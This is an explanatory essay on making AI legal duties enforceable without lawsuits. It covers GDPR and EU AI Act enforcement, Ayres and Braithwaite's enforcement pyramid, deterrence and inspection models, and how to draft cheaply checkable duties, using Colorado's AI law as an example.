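# Designing AI obligations that are enforceable without lawsuits

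## What it means to enforce a duty without going to court

Enforcing a legal duty means acting against a person or organisation that fails to do what the law requires. Laws on artificial intelligence place duties mainly on providers, which develop or sell AI systems, and deployers, which use those systems in their own activities. When either breaks a duty, a court can order it to comply or to pay. But in many areas of business regulation, a public authority acts before any court does. It investigates, tells the organisation what to change and, if necessary, imposes an administrative penalty, which is a fine the authority sets itself without a prior court judgment. Parking tickets work this way in many countries, as does much of tax and food safety law.

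Enforcing a duty without lawsuits means designing the law so that the authority settles the great majority of breaches itself. A firm can still challenge a fine in court, and a person can still go to court if the authority ignores their complaint. This approach draws heavily on responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should begin with persuasion and move up an "enforcement pyramid" of sanctions only when a firm does not cooperate. Much of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from data protection.

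### One breach, two routes

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's data protection authorities coordinate their work, publishes a selection of their cases each year. In a case from Hamburg (EDPB, 2026), a finance company's software rejected several customers' credit card applications without human involvement, although the customers had good credit ratings. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them the explanation required by the EU's law on personal data, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016).

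Suppose one of the customers sues. The GDPR's articles on remedies, reproduced in *CHAPTER VIII* on the website of the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, let her choose between the courts of a country where the company has an establishment and those of the country where she lives. To get compensation, she has to prove that the company broke the regulation, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. The damage need not be financial, but the harm from a refused credit card is hard to value, and the company holds the records that would explain the refusal. If she proves all this, the company can escape liability only by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for what happened. If the judge rules for her, the company owes her money once the judgment takes effect, which an appeal can delay. The judgment does not directly help the other customers.

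Suppose instead that she complains to the data protection authority, the public body that enforces personal data law where she lives. Filing costs her nothing. The authority has to investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell her the outcome. It takes over the job of establishing the breach, and it has powers that she lacks. It can audit the company, enter its premises and order it to hand over any information the authority needs. Refusing access is a further breach, in the GDPR's highest bracket of fines. Nobody has to prove damage, which matters only when the authority decides whether to fine the company and how much.

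Hamburg's authority fined the company €492,000, in a case that ran from 2024 to 2025. The decision itself requires a company in this position to pay the fine, and if the company does not challenge it in time, no judge sees the case. The customers get none of that money. An authority can order the company to answer their requests, but a customer who also wants compensation has to agree on it with the company or sue.

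For AI systems, the most important difference between a lawsuit and enforcement by an authority is probably access to evidence. A person refused by an algorithm usually knows only the result, so she cannot meet a rule that requires her to prove how the system went wrong. An authority with the power to demand the file avoids or reduces this problem, though it still needs staff who can read the file.

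Some legal systems do not let an authority impose fines, and constitutional limits narrow the power in others. For the first group, the GDPR allows the authority to propose a fine and a court to impose it. Denmark uses this arrangement. Its case against ILVA, a furniture company that kept personal data for longer than the law allows, ran from 2018 to 2025. A district court fined ILVA about €13,300, because it based the fine on the company's own turnover and not that of its corporate group. On appeal, the High Court referred two questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, and then raised the fine to about €200,700, the level the Danish authority had originally proposed.

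Comparing the two cases by length, seven years against one, is unfair because ILVA raised a real legal question about whose turnover counts, and every authority in the EU can now use the answer. Administrative cases can also take years. The Irish authority opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of user data to China in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025, with fines of €530 million. The Danish arrangement changes who has to act next. Where an authority can fine by its own decision, the fine stands unless the firm goes to court. In Denmark, a firm that does not accept the proposed fine can wait, because only a court can impose it.

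Most fines are small. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) country figures for 2025 add up to 2,161 fines worth about €1.16 billion, with Ireland and France accounting for nearly nine-tenths of the money. Slovakia issued the most fines, 542, at an average of roughly €865, and few firms are likely to hire lawyers over a sum like that. Court cases tend to concern the large fines. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025, most of them brought by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok. WhatsApp's challenge to a 2021 decision was still before the Court of Justice in February 2026, on the preliminary question of whether the courts could hear it.

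Courts can also intervene when an authority does too little. Under the GDPR, a person can sue the authority itself if it does not handle their complaint or does not update them on it within three months.

### How an authority learns of a breach

An authority can act only on what it knows, and it has three main ways of finding out. A register is an official list on which firms or systems covered by a law must appear. An audit is a structured check of a firm or system against stated criteria by someone other than the team responsible for it. A complaint is a report of a breach from outside, usually from someone the breach has affected.

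Complaints, audits and registers each miss some problems, as the credit card case illustrates. The refused customers could complain because they knew they had been refused. If the software had instead given one group of applicants lower credit limits than another, no single customer would have had other limits to compare with her own, and only someone who tested the system across thousands of applications would have found the pattern. A register would have revealed neither problem, but it would have shown the authority that this lender used such a system, which an authority needs to know before it can choose whom to audit.

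In practice the categories blur a little. Firms often report on themselves, as when a bank notifies the authority that it has lost control of customer data. Under the GDPR, the fine depends partly on how the infringement came to light, including whether the firm reported it. Authorities also send questionnaires, which are less thorough than audits. In 2025, 32 European authorities jointly checked how organisations handle requests to erase personal data, and 764 organisations responded, from small firms to public bodies. Their own accounts are weaker evidence than inspections, but inspecting them all would have cost much more.

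### Three families of duty

Most current duties on AI developers and users fall into three groups, and all three can apply to one product. Credit-scoring software is one example. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies it as "high-risk", along with software that does such things as sort job applications or mark students.

Duties to register or report require a firm to put something on record with an authority. Under the AI Act, even a provider that concludes its system is exempt from the high-risk class must register it in an EU database. The authority can detect a breach by checking for a missing entry.

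Duties to test and document require a firm to examine its own system and keep the results. The provider of the scoring software must show that the software meets the Act's requirements before selling it. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it does so through "internal control", which means the provider assesses itself without an outside body. The same procedure applies to most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list. An authority can tell at once whether the documents exist, but judging whether the testing was any good is much harder and requires somebody to read them.

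The third family consists of duties to inform people and correct errors. The lender using the software must explain a refusal to the customer, and under the GDPR an authority can order it to correct inaccurate personal data. The Hamburg company broke a duty of this kind. Complaints are a good way to enforce these duties because people know when they haven't received an answer.

### Who enforces the GDPR and the AI Act

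The GDPR relies on national authorities, at least one in every member state, that are independent of government. They can issue warnings, reprimands and orders, ban the use of data, and impose fines. Fines for breaches of people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. It investigates, drafts a decision and sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) makes a binding decision. In 2025 this procedure produced 572 final decisions. The EDPB did not have to settle any disputes that year, which it sees as a sign of growing consensus.

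The EU's AI Act splits enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes as a hybrid. National market surveillance authorities, a type of body that also polices product safety under EU law, supervise most AI systems. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it orders the firm to correct the fault or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most. If the firm does not comply, the authority can ban the system from the national market. The Commission, through its AI Office, alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which are large models that can perform many different tasks. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also had sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest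 online platforms and search engines. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for practices that the Act bans outright, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine that the AI Office or the Commission sets.

Under the GDPR, people can complain about the handling of their own data and insist on an answer. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, whether or not it affects them, but the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its market surveillance. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as an essential contribution to enforcement. But the Act gives individuals rather little in return for complaining, and it has no counterpart to the GDPR's right to compensation.

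Enforcing the EU AI Act without going to court also depends on having national authorities in place. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025. Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states. As of 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, nine states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, twelve had partly done so, and six had designated none.

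The Act's duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the dates. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards firms were supposed to use to show compliance were not ready. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the last row, which comes from the text in Osborne Clarke.

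| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of all the duties then in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
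| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit, hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The stand-alone high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, so the delay is sixteen months, and longer for some systems. Except for systems for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender's scoring software that goes on sale in November 2027 and is not significantly redesigned can therefore stay outside them indefinitely, and a customer refused credit will have to rely on the GDPR, as the customers in Hamburg did.

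## Matching the response to the firm: the enforcement pyramid

An authority that has found a breach still has to decide how hard to respond. An informal request takes a phone call, while a contested fine takes months of staff time and may end up before a judge anyway. The best-known answer comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which advises regulators to escalate when persuasion fails and to ease off once the firm cooperates.

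Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite were trying to settle an old dispute over whether companies obey only under threat or can be persuaded. Braithwaite had interviewed managers and watched inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and had found that managers were motivated by money and by a sense of responsibility, often both in the same person. A manager who sees herself as responsible resents an inspector who treats her as a cheat, and may stop trying to do more than the minimum. A manager who cares only about money takes advantage of an inspector who never punishes. Inspectors usually can't tell the two apart in advance, so they start with persuasion and use harsher measures if the firm's reaction shows they are necessary.

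Ayres and Braithwaite cite a rough estimate that Chester Bowles based on his experience with US price controls in the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat of punishing the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impression, but if they are even roughly right, punishing a few firms matters mostly for its effect on the 75%.

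### The rungs

The book's enforcement pyramid has six levels, and the width of each level represents its share of enforcement activity. The table applies the six levels to a lender that does not explain its credit refusals, under a hypothetical law that provides all of them.

| Level, from the base up | What the lender would face |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | An official explains what an explanation must contain and asks the lender to start sending them |
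| Warning letter | The authority puts the breach on record and says what will follow |
| Civil monetary penalty | The lender pays a fine, which the authority can set itself if the law allows administrative penalties |
| Criminal prosecution | The lender or its managers stand trial |
| Suspension | The lender has to stop using the software, or stop lending, for a time |
| Revocation | The lender permanently loses its licence |

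The particular levels matter less than having enough of them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe regulators whose only real power is to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that no regulator will do it over an ordinary breach, and the station knows this, so the threat has little effect. They also imagine a law with five offences of rising seriousness and only two sanctions, which suit the third and fourth. The two mildest offences go unpunished because either sanction would look excessive, and the worst gets a punishment that the public thinks is too light. Adding milder and harsher sanctions would fix this.

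The GDPR's range of sanctions comes fairly close to the design, though the law leaves it to the authorities whether to climb in order.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the more of the regulator's work can stay at the base, because firms settle early to avoid escalation. They call such a regulator a "benign big gun". The idea came from Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky's study of 96 Australian agencies. One cluster of agencies had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or keeping a new drug off the market, and hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals better than others did, so Ayres and Braithwaite present the claim as a hypothesis.

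The top sanction's deterrent effect also depends partly on how severe and likely it seems. The British water pollution inspectors studied by the sociologist Keith Hawkins could threaten only derisory fines, so they talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make prosecution seem inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last long in a country where firms litigate more readily. They cite the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, as an example to avoid. In their account, it annoyed firms without frightening them by imposing frequent petty fines with no serious sanction to follow.

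### Why start softly? The repeated game

The case for trying persuasion first holds even if managers lack good intentions. The political scientist John Scholz derived it from a game in which the regulator cares only about reducing pollution and the firm only about cutting costs. The regulator can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or be strict and insist on the letter of the rules. The firm can comply in good faith or evade. The book reproduces his illustrative figures for the sulphur removed each year and the firm's annual cost.

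| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies in good faith** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the two meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost to the firm of $3 million, although both would have preferred 100 tons and $2 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

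If the firm and the regulator meet every year, the regulator can play "tit for tat". It is flexible in the first year, and after that it is flexible if the firm complied the year before and strict if the firm evaded. A firm that evades once pays $1 million that year. The next year it faces a strict regulator and pays $4 million to comply, after which the regulator relaxes. It pays $5 million over the two years, compared with $4 million if it had complied in both. Compared with complying throughout, a firm that evades every year saves $1 million in the first year and loses $1 million in every later one. Tit for tat can therefore make evasion unprofitable without ruinous fines, but only if the firm expects to meet the regulator again.

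In real negotiations, a firm can gain by stalling, since delay postpones its costs and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the pressure therefore has to rise while the firm stalls, through higher penalties and more frequent inspections.

### The third player

Repeated, friendly contact lets a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate, but it also lets the firm capture or bribe the regulator. The usual remedies, rotating inspectors and writing narrower rules, make cooperation harder.

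The book's solution is "tripartism", which brings a public interest group into the relationship between the regulator and the firm. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute just as the regulator can. The clearest case is workplace safety, where a union's safety representative goes round with the inspector, joins the closing meeting, receives the report and can take action herself if the inspector wrongly lets a breach go. Groups can be captured too, so the book recommends letting rival groups compete for the role. For the credit software, the group might be a consumer association.

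The right to sue fits poorly in a system meant to avoid lawsuits. A law could keep the first two rights and replace the third with a right to demand a reasoned decision from the authority, with a court as the last resort. A lazy regulator would then face less pressure, but most of it would probably remain, because much of the benefit comes from having an outsider who knows what was in the file.

Later writers have paid much less attention to tripartism than to the pyramid. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that the literature largely reduced the theory to its pyramid, neglecting the political questions about regulating business that mattered most to Ayres and Braithwaite. Braithwaite himself still gives priority to the third party, writing in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, that without one, "money power" will capture and corrupt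 regulation.

### What a fine has to exceed

For a firm that cares only about money, and looks only at the current year, there is a simple condition. Let *p* be the probability that the authority detects the breach and fines it, *F* the fine, and *G* what the firm gains by breaching. The firm complies if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a lender saves €30,000 a year by not employing anybody to write explanations. The authority inspects 10% of lenders each year, always spots the breach when it inspects, and fines the lender €200,000. The expected fine is €20,000 a year, so the lender breaches. To deter it, the authority would need to raise the fine above €300,000 or inspect more than 15% of lenders. If it could inspect only 1%, the fine would have to exceed €3 million.

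The fine needed to deter a firm is sometimes more than the firm can pay, and imposing it hurts employees and creditors. Scholars call this the "deterrence trap". *The “Compliance” Trap* (Parker 2006) illustrates it with price-fixing cases that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) won. Members of a fire protection cartel made more than fifty times as much as they paid in penalties. An electrical transformer cartel's estimated profits were more than twice its penalties. Neither penalty would have deterred a calculating firm even if detection had been certain, and many of the small businesses in the fire protection cartel could not have paid the maximum fine.

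### Harrington's two groups

The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied a good part of the time. The economist Winston Harrington explained this in 1988 with a model in which the regulator moves firms between two groups according to their last inspection. The group with the bad record faces more inspections and higher fines.

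The same lender has €30,000 to gain from a breach and faces a fine of €200,000. Instead of inspecting 10% of all lenders, the authority now inspects 5% of those with a good record and 14% of those with a bad one. For simplicity, the fine is the same in both groups. A lender caught in breach moves to the bad group, and returns to the good group once an inspector finds it complying. The expected fine is €10,000 a year in the good group and €28,000 in the bad group. Both are below €30,000, so the simple condition predicts that every lender will always breach.

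But a lender in the bad group also has to consider future years. If it keeps breaching, it stays there and pays €28,000 a year on average. If it complies, it pays €30,000 a year but has a 14% chance each year of returning to the good group, where breaching costs only €10,000 a year. So it complies until an inspector clears it, then breaches until an inspector catches it. On average it spends 20 years in the good group and then about 7 in the bad one, and pays roughly €15,300 a year overall.

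In any given year, about 26% of lenders comply, compared with none under random inspection. The authority also inspects fewer lenders, about 7.4% a year instead of 10%. If it cleared only half of the compliant lenders it inspected, they would stay in the bad group for twice as long, compliance would rise to about 42%, and the inspection rate would still be under 9%. Economists call this effect "enforcement leverage". In this example, it works even on a firm so impatient that it values next year's money at half of this year's.

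Compliance by a quarter or two-fifths of firms is modest, and in this version all of it comes from firms with a bad record. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results also depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and need not hold without those assumptions. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people play the model in a laboratory, their behaviour changed less sharply than it predicts. Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to bounded rationality, meaning that people do not work out the optimal strategy exactly. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation for the original puzzle, a model in which the agency tolerates some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. This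 is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite's flexible inspector does.

Keeping a record for each firm is still useful, because the authority can use it to decide how closely to look at that firm. This takes little work for an authority that already has a list of the firms it supervises.

### Tests in the field

The best experimental evidence on choosing whom to inspect comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials. The treated plants improved their compliance only slightly.

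Doubling inspections did less than might have been expected, which the researchers attribute to poor targeting, since the extra visits were random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the result for the random visits, which the experiment measured directly. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

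This supports the part of Harrington's model that concentrates inspections on suspect firms. The experiment varied how often inspectors came, not how they responded to what they found, so it doesn't test the pyramid.

Fewer studies test the pyramid itself. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, note that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole, although substantial evidence lay behind the policy ideas. One reason is that "responsive" can mean two things. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator matches its toughness to the firm's last move. In the "restorative justice" version, which grew out of Braithwaite's later work, respect and dialogue matter more. A regulator could easily do well on one and badly on the other, so a study has to measure them separately.

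Parker and Nielsen also provide much of the survey evidence on firms that deal with the ACCC. For *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, they surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses about their internal systems for complying with competition and consumer law. The ACCC encouraged firms to adopt these systems and sometimes forced them to. Their earlier research, which Parker cites, found that businesses agreed more strongly with the law's consumer protection goals than with its competition goals. A survey like this can show what large firms think and say they do, but not what small firms do or what any firm would have done under a different regulator.

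Braithwaite's own list of supporting evidence includes a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime and more than a hundred working papers on tax, many of them qualitative. This is a fair body of experience, but not a trial in which a regulator used the pyramid on some firms and not on others.

### Firms that meet the regulator once

Tit for tat depends on the regulator and the firm meeting again, but many firms rarely see an inspector. Half of the Gujarat plants got less than one visit a year, even though the regulator watched their industry fairly closely. Small companies that use AI software to sort job applicants may never deal with their regulator.

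Ayres and Braithwaite accept the point for one-off encounters, such as when a traveller breaks customs rules in a foreign country. A traveller who cares only about money will cheat every time, and persuasion will fail. But they argue that the state has the resources to punish everybody only for the most serious offences. For lesser ones, they suggest that it may do better to ask for voluntary correction from the people willing to make it.

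Trade associations can partly solve this problem. Even if each firm meets the regulator only once, its association deals with the regulator constantly and has a reason to discipline members whose behaviour could bring harsher rules on the whole industry. The book proposes a second pyramid for this purpose, rising from self-regulation to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write rules that the state approves and enforces, and then to detailed state rules with optional and finally automatic punishment. This seems plausible for banks, which have strong associations, but much less so for the thousands of unrelated businesses that buy the same AI tool.

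### The compliance trap

Parker's objection starts from the ACCC's successes. The agency has to ask a court to impose fines, and the fines were low by international standards, so it also put pressure on firms by publicising cases, pursuing individual managers as well as companies, and requiring compliance programmes. Most cartel cases between 1997 and 2003 settled, and the agency won the vast majority of the rest.

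The settlement with the freight company TNT shows how this worked. The agency opened negotiations by suggesting A$23 million and settled the same afternoon for A$6 million. A company insider told Parker that the damaging newspaper stories, at least one a week, may have been a bigger incentive to settle than the legal costs. TNT then announced that it accepted no guilt.

The agency treated price-fixing as a moral wrong, but many firms saw it as a technical breach that carried a penalty. They thought the agency's publicity was unfair, and the heads of some of Australia's largest companies attacked it openly. Parker argues that a regulator in this position faces a "compliance trap". If it presses the moral case, businesses feel stigmatised and lobby to weaken the regulator, but if it backs off, it changes nothing. She thinks no enforcement technique can get the regulator out, because the trap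 exists only where the law lacks political support.

She chose her four cases because everyone regarded them as successes, which makes the trap more worrying if it appeared even there. But her evidence comes from interviews, which are better at showing resentment than at showing whether resentful firms later broke the law. An authority that can set adequate fines itself would probably need less publicity and moral pressure. It would still have to expect more resistance to duties that firms regard as paperwork than to a ban on, say, AI-generated child abuse images.

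### More things to respond to

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008), which drew on about fifty interviews at the UK's environment department, Defra, raises some practical objections to the pyramid. When several authorities share a job, as Defra, local councils and the police did with illegally dumped waste, a firm hears several messages and may not know which authority to listen to. The law may not provide the sanctions in the middle of the pyramid, and the agency may lack the evidence or political backing to escalate. With fishing boats, inspectors could check only a small proportion of vessels and landings, and nobody could tell how many breaches they missed, so the regulator had little to respond to.

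They also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's complaint that the pyramid is unfair because it ties punishment to cooperation instead of harm. A firm that injures many people and apologises may be punished less than one that commits a trivial breach and argues. Guidelines can limit this, for example by setting a minimum response for serious harm, but they make enforcement somewhat less flexible.

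Baldwin and Black's alternative asks the regulator to respond to five things besides compliance: the firm's culture and way of thinking, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own performance, and changes in any of these. The list is reasonable, but it is hard to know how an inspector should apply it day to day. Baldwin and Black themselves raise the concern that regulators may not have the budget for it. The most useful part is probably the requirement that regulators check whether their strategy works, since they don't do this automatically.

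The more practical amendment is to skip levels of the pyramid. If an authority already knows that a certain type of firm ignores advice, starting with advice wastes time. Braithwaite later accepted a version of this in which negotiation still comes first, but how the regulator escalates depends on the firm: dialogue for the well-meaning, deterrence for the calculating, and removal from the market for the incompetent or irrational. This requires good information about firms, which the Gujarat regulator lacked. Regulators may also have reason to start higher on the pyramid when the harm could be catastrophic, which matters most for developers of the most powerful AI models.

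### Large firms that persuasion does not move

Very large companies deal with their regulators constantly, so the pyramid, which relies on repeated dealings, should work well with them. The difficulty is at the top, where Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with formidable powers it rarely uses is vulnerable to defeat the first time it tries to use them. Large firms have the lawyers to defeat it. A firm that can contest a decision for years, as WhatsApp has done, has little reason to fear a more severe sanction.

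Raising the maximum fine is the obvious response, and Australia and several other countries did so for cartels. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, question the assumption that higher sanctions automatically produce more compliance. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* draws on research into political uprisings, which found that nonviolent resistance succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent fringe makes a peaceful movement less effective. It therefore rejects the "benign big gun" as a general theory of how to regulate social action. Uprisings are very different from fines on companies, so this is weak evidence against the pyramid in business regulation, but it is evidence against the idea that a harsher peak always helps.

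Ayres and Braithwaite suggest choosing one strong case with political support and winning it, so that other firms adjust their expectations. For poor countries whose governments can't stand up to powerful companies, Braithwaite has since proposed "networked escalation", in which the regulator recruits others, such as campaign groups, to add the pressure it lacks. National authorities dealing with the largest AI companies may be in a similar position, even in rich countries.

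### The pyramid and AI since 2025

Recent work on AI has borrowed the pyramid's structure more than the game-theoretic reasoning behind it. In *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, Lobel (2025) uses it to classify the tools of AI regulation from softer and more collaborative to harder and more adversarial, and argues that regulators should be attentive to the whole range. This classification helps legislators see which tools are missing, but it doesn't specify when an authority should move from one to the next.

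This is now a practical question in the United States, where state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026). *Mapping AI Policy*, the guide for policymakers that reports these figures, lists seven factors to weigh in designing a rule. One is whether the state can enforce it, which the guide frames as a choice between certain penalties and severe ones. These correspond to *p* and *F* in the deterrence condition. For an authority with a small staff, relying on *F* is tempting because a legislature can raise the maximum fine for free.

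*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) goes further from the original and presents its proposal as a step beyond enforced self-regulation. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete with each other and could build automated tools to monitor their clients. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate.

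The proposal would partly solve the problem of firms that deal with the regulator only once. The government would deal repeatedly with a few private regulators, and could respond to bad work by auditing more closely and eventually revoking a licence. But each private regulator would depend on the firms it polices for its income, and a strict one could lose clients to a lenient one. This would bring back the capture problem, which the government would have to detect from outside. Ayres and Braithwaite would respond by giving a public interest group access to the same files.

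## Writing a duty whose breach can be checked cheaply

An authority must first establish that a breach happened, whichever level of the pyramid it starts from. The cost of doing so depends largely on how the legislature worded the duty. An authority with a fixed budget checks fewer firms when each check is expensive, so the wording affects *p*, the probability of a fine, in the condition *p* × *F* > *G*.

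Suppose an authority has €200,000 a year to police 1,000 lenders, each of which can save €30,000 by breaching a duty. If it needs a €20,000 expert inquiry to establish a breach, it can examine ten lenders, or 1%, and the fine has to exceed €3 million to deter a breach. If an official only has to compare the date of a decision with the date of a letter, at €500 a lender, the authority can examine 400 lenders, and a fine above €75,000 is enough.

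The easiest breaches to prove are those that a missing filing, a missed date or an unanswered request establishes without any inquiry into the quality of the firm's conduct. If an authority asks a lender for a document by 1 March and hears nothing, it needs only the request and proof of delivery to show a breach on 2 March. The lender can argue that the law does not apply to it or that it had a good excuse, but it can dispute little else. Tax offices have long fined people for late returns on this basis, whether or not the tax itself was right.

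### A drafting test

Six questions help to show how close a draft duty comes to this.

1. Can someone see the breach from outside the firm, or in a single document?
2. Is there a date by which the firm must act?
3. Is one named entity responsible?
4. Is there a countable unit, such as a day, a person or a system?
5. Must the firm produce the proof?
6. Is silence itself a breach?

Without a date, a firm that has done nothing can claim to be about to start. Naming one entity matters more for AI than for most products, because a decision about one job applicant may involve a model developer, a software vendor and an employer, each of which can blame the others. A countable unit lets the authority calculate a penalty and the firm calculate the cost of another week's delay. The questions about proof and silence are needed because the firm holds the evidence, and a firm with something to hide will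 withhold it if it loses nothing by doing so.

Few duties pass on every question, and some important ones never will. The test is mainly useful for finding which part of a duty will be expensive to enforce before its wording is final.

### "Reasonable care" in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and housing. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age.

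Suppose an employer's software shortlists fewer women than men. As with unequal credit limits, no single applicant can see this. Even with the data, the state's attorney general has to choose a measure of fairness, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them mutually exclusive. He could look for equal shortlisting rates, or check whether shortlisted men and women do equally well in the job, and software can easily pass one test and fail the other. Because the duty is to take care, he also has to show that the employer should have foreseen the disparity and that a careful employer would have done something about it, and both sides would hire experts.

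The duty does badly on most of the other questions too. An employer's failure to be careful has no specific date. The developer and the employer both owe the duty, and each holds part of the evidence. Colorado's general consumer protection law counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction involved, but the attorney general would have to work out which applicants the carelessness affected. An employer that keeps quiet is no worse off, because the attorney general has to prove the lack of care.

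The 2024 law also contained more specific duties, whose breach is much cheaper to check. A deployer had to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data and risks, at least once a year. A developer had to hand over its documentation within 90 days if the attorney general asked for it. But the legislature tied these duties to the broad duty of reasonable care in a way that favoured firms. If a firm met them, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general had to rebut that presumption. If it skipped them, it lost the presumption, but the attorney general still had to prove a lack of care. A drafter who wanted cheap enforcement would also have made the law presume a lack of care when a firm skipped them.

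For employers that use software to rank applicants, the duty of care could become something like this:

- By 31 January each year, the employer files a table for each system, giving the shortlisting rate by sex, race and age band, calculated by a method that the attorney general publishes.
- If any group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's, the employer files a written justification, or a description of what it has changed, within 30 days.
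- The employer keeps the underlying data for three years and hands it over within 15 days of a request.
- For each system and each week that a filing or an answer is late, the employer owes a fixed sum, and the attorney general may presume that it did not test the system.

The 80% threshold comes from guidelines on hiring tests that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rewritten duty uses a fixed threshold to avoid arguments about what counts as fair. The main weakness of this approach is that an employer can stay above 80% and still discriminate, or fall below it for reasons that a court would accept. Falling below the threshold therefore triggers a duty to explain, not a fine. Some applicants will decline to state their sex or race, so the published method has to cover missing answers.

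### What Colorado did instead

The reasonable-care duty never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Senators introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

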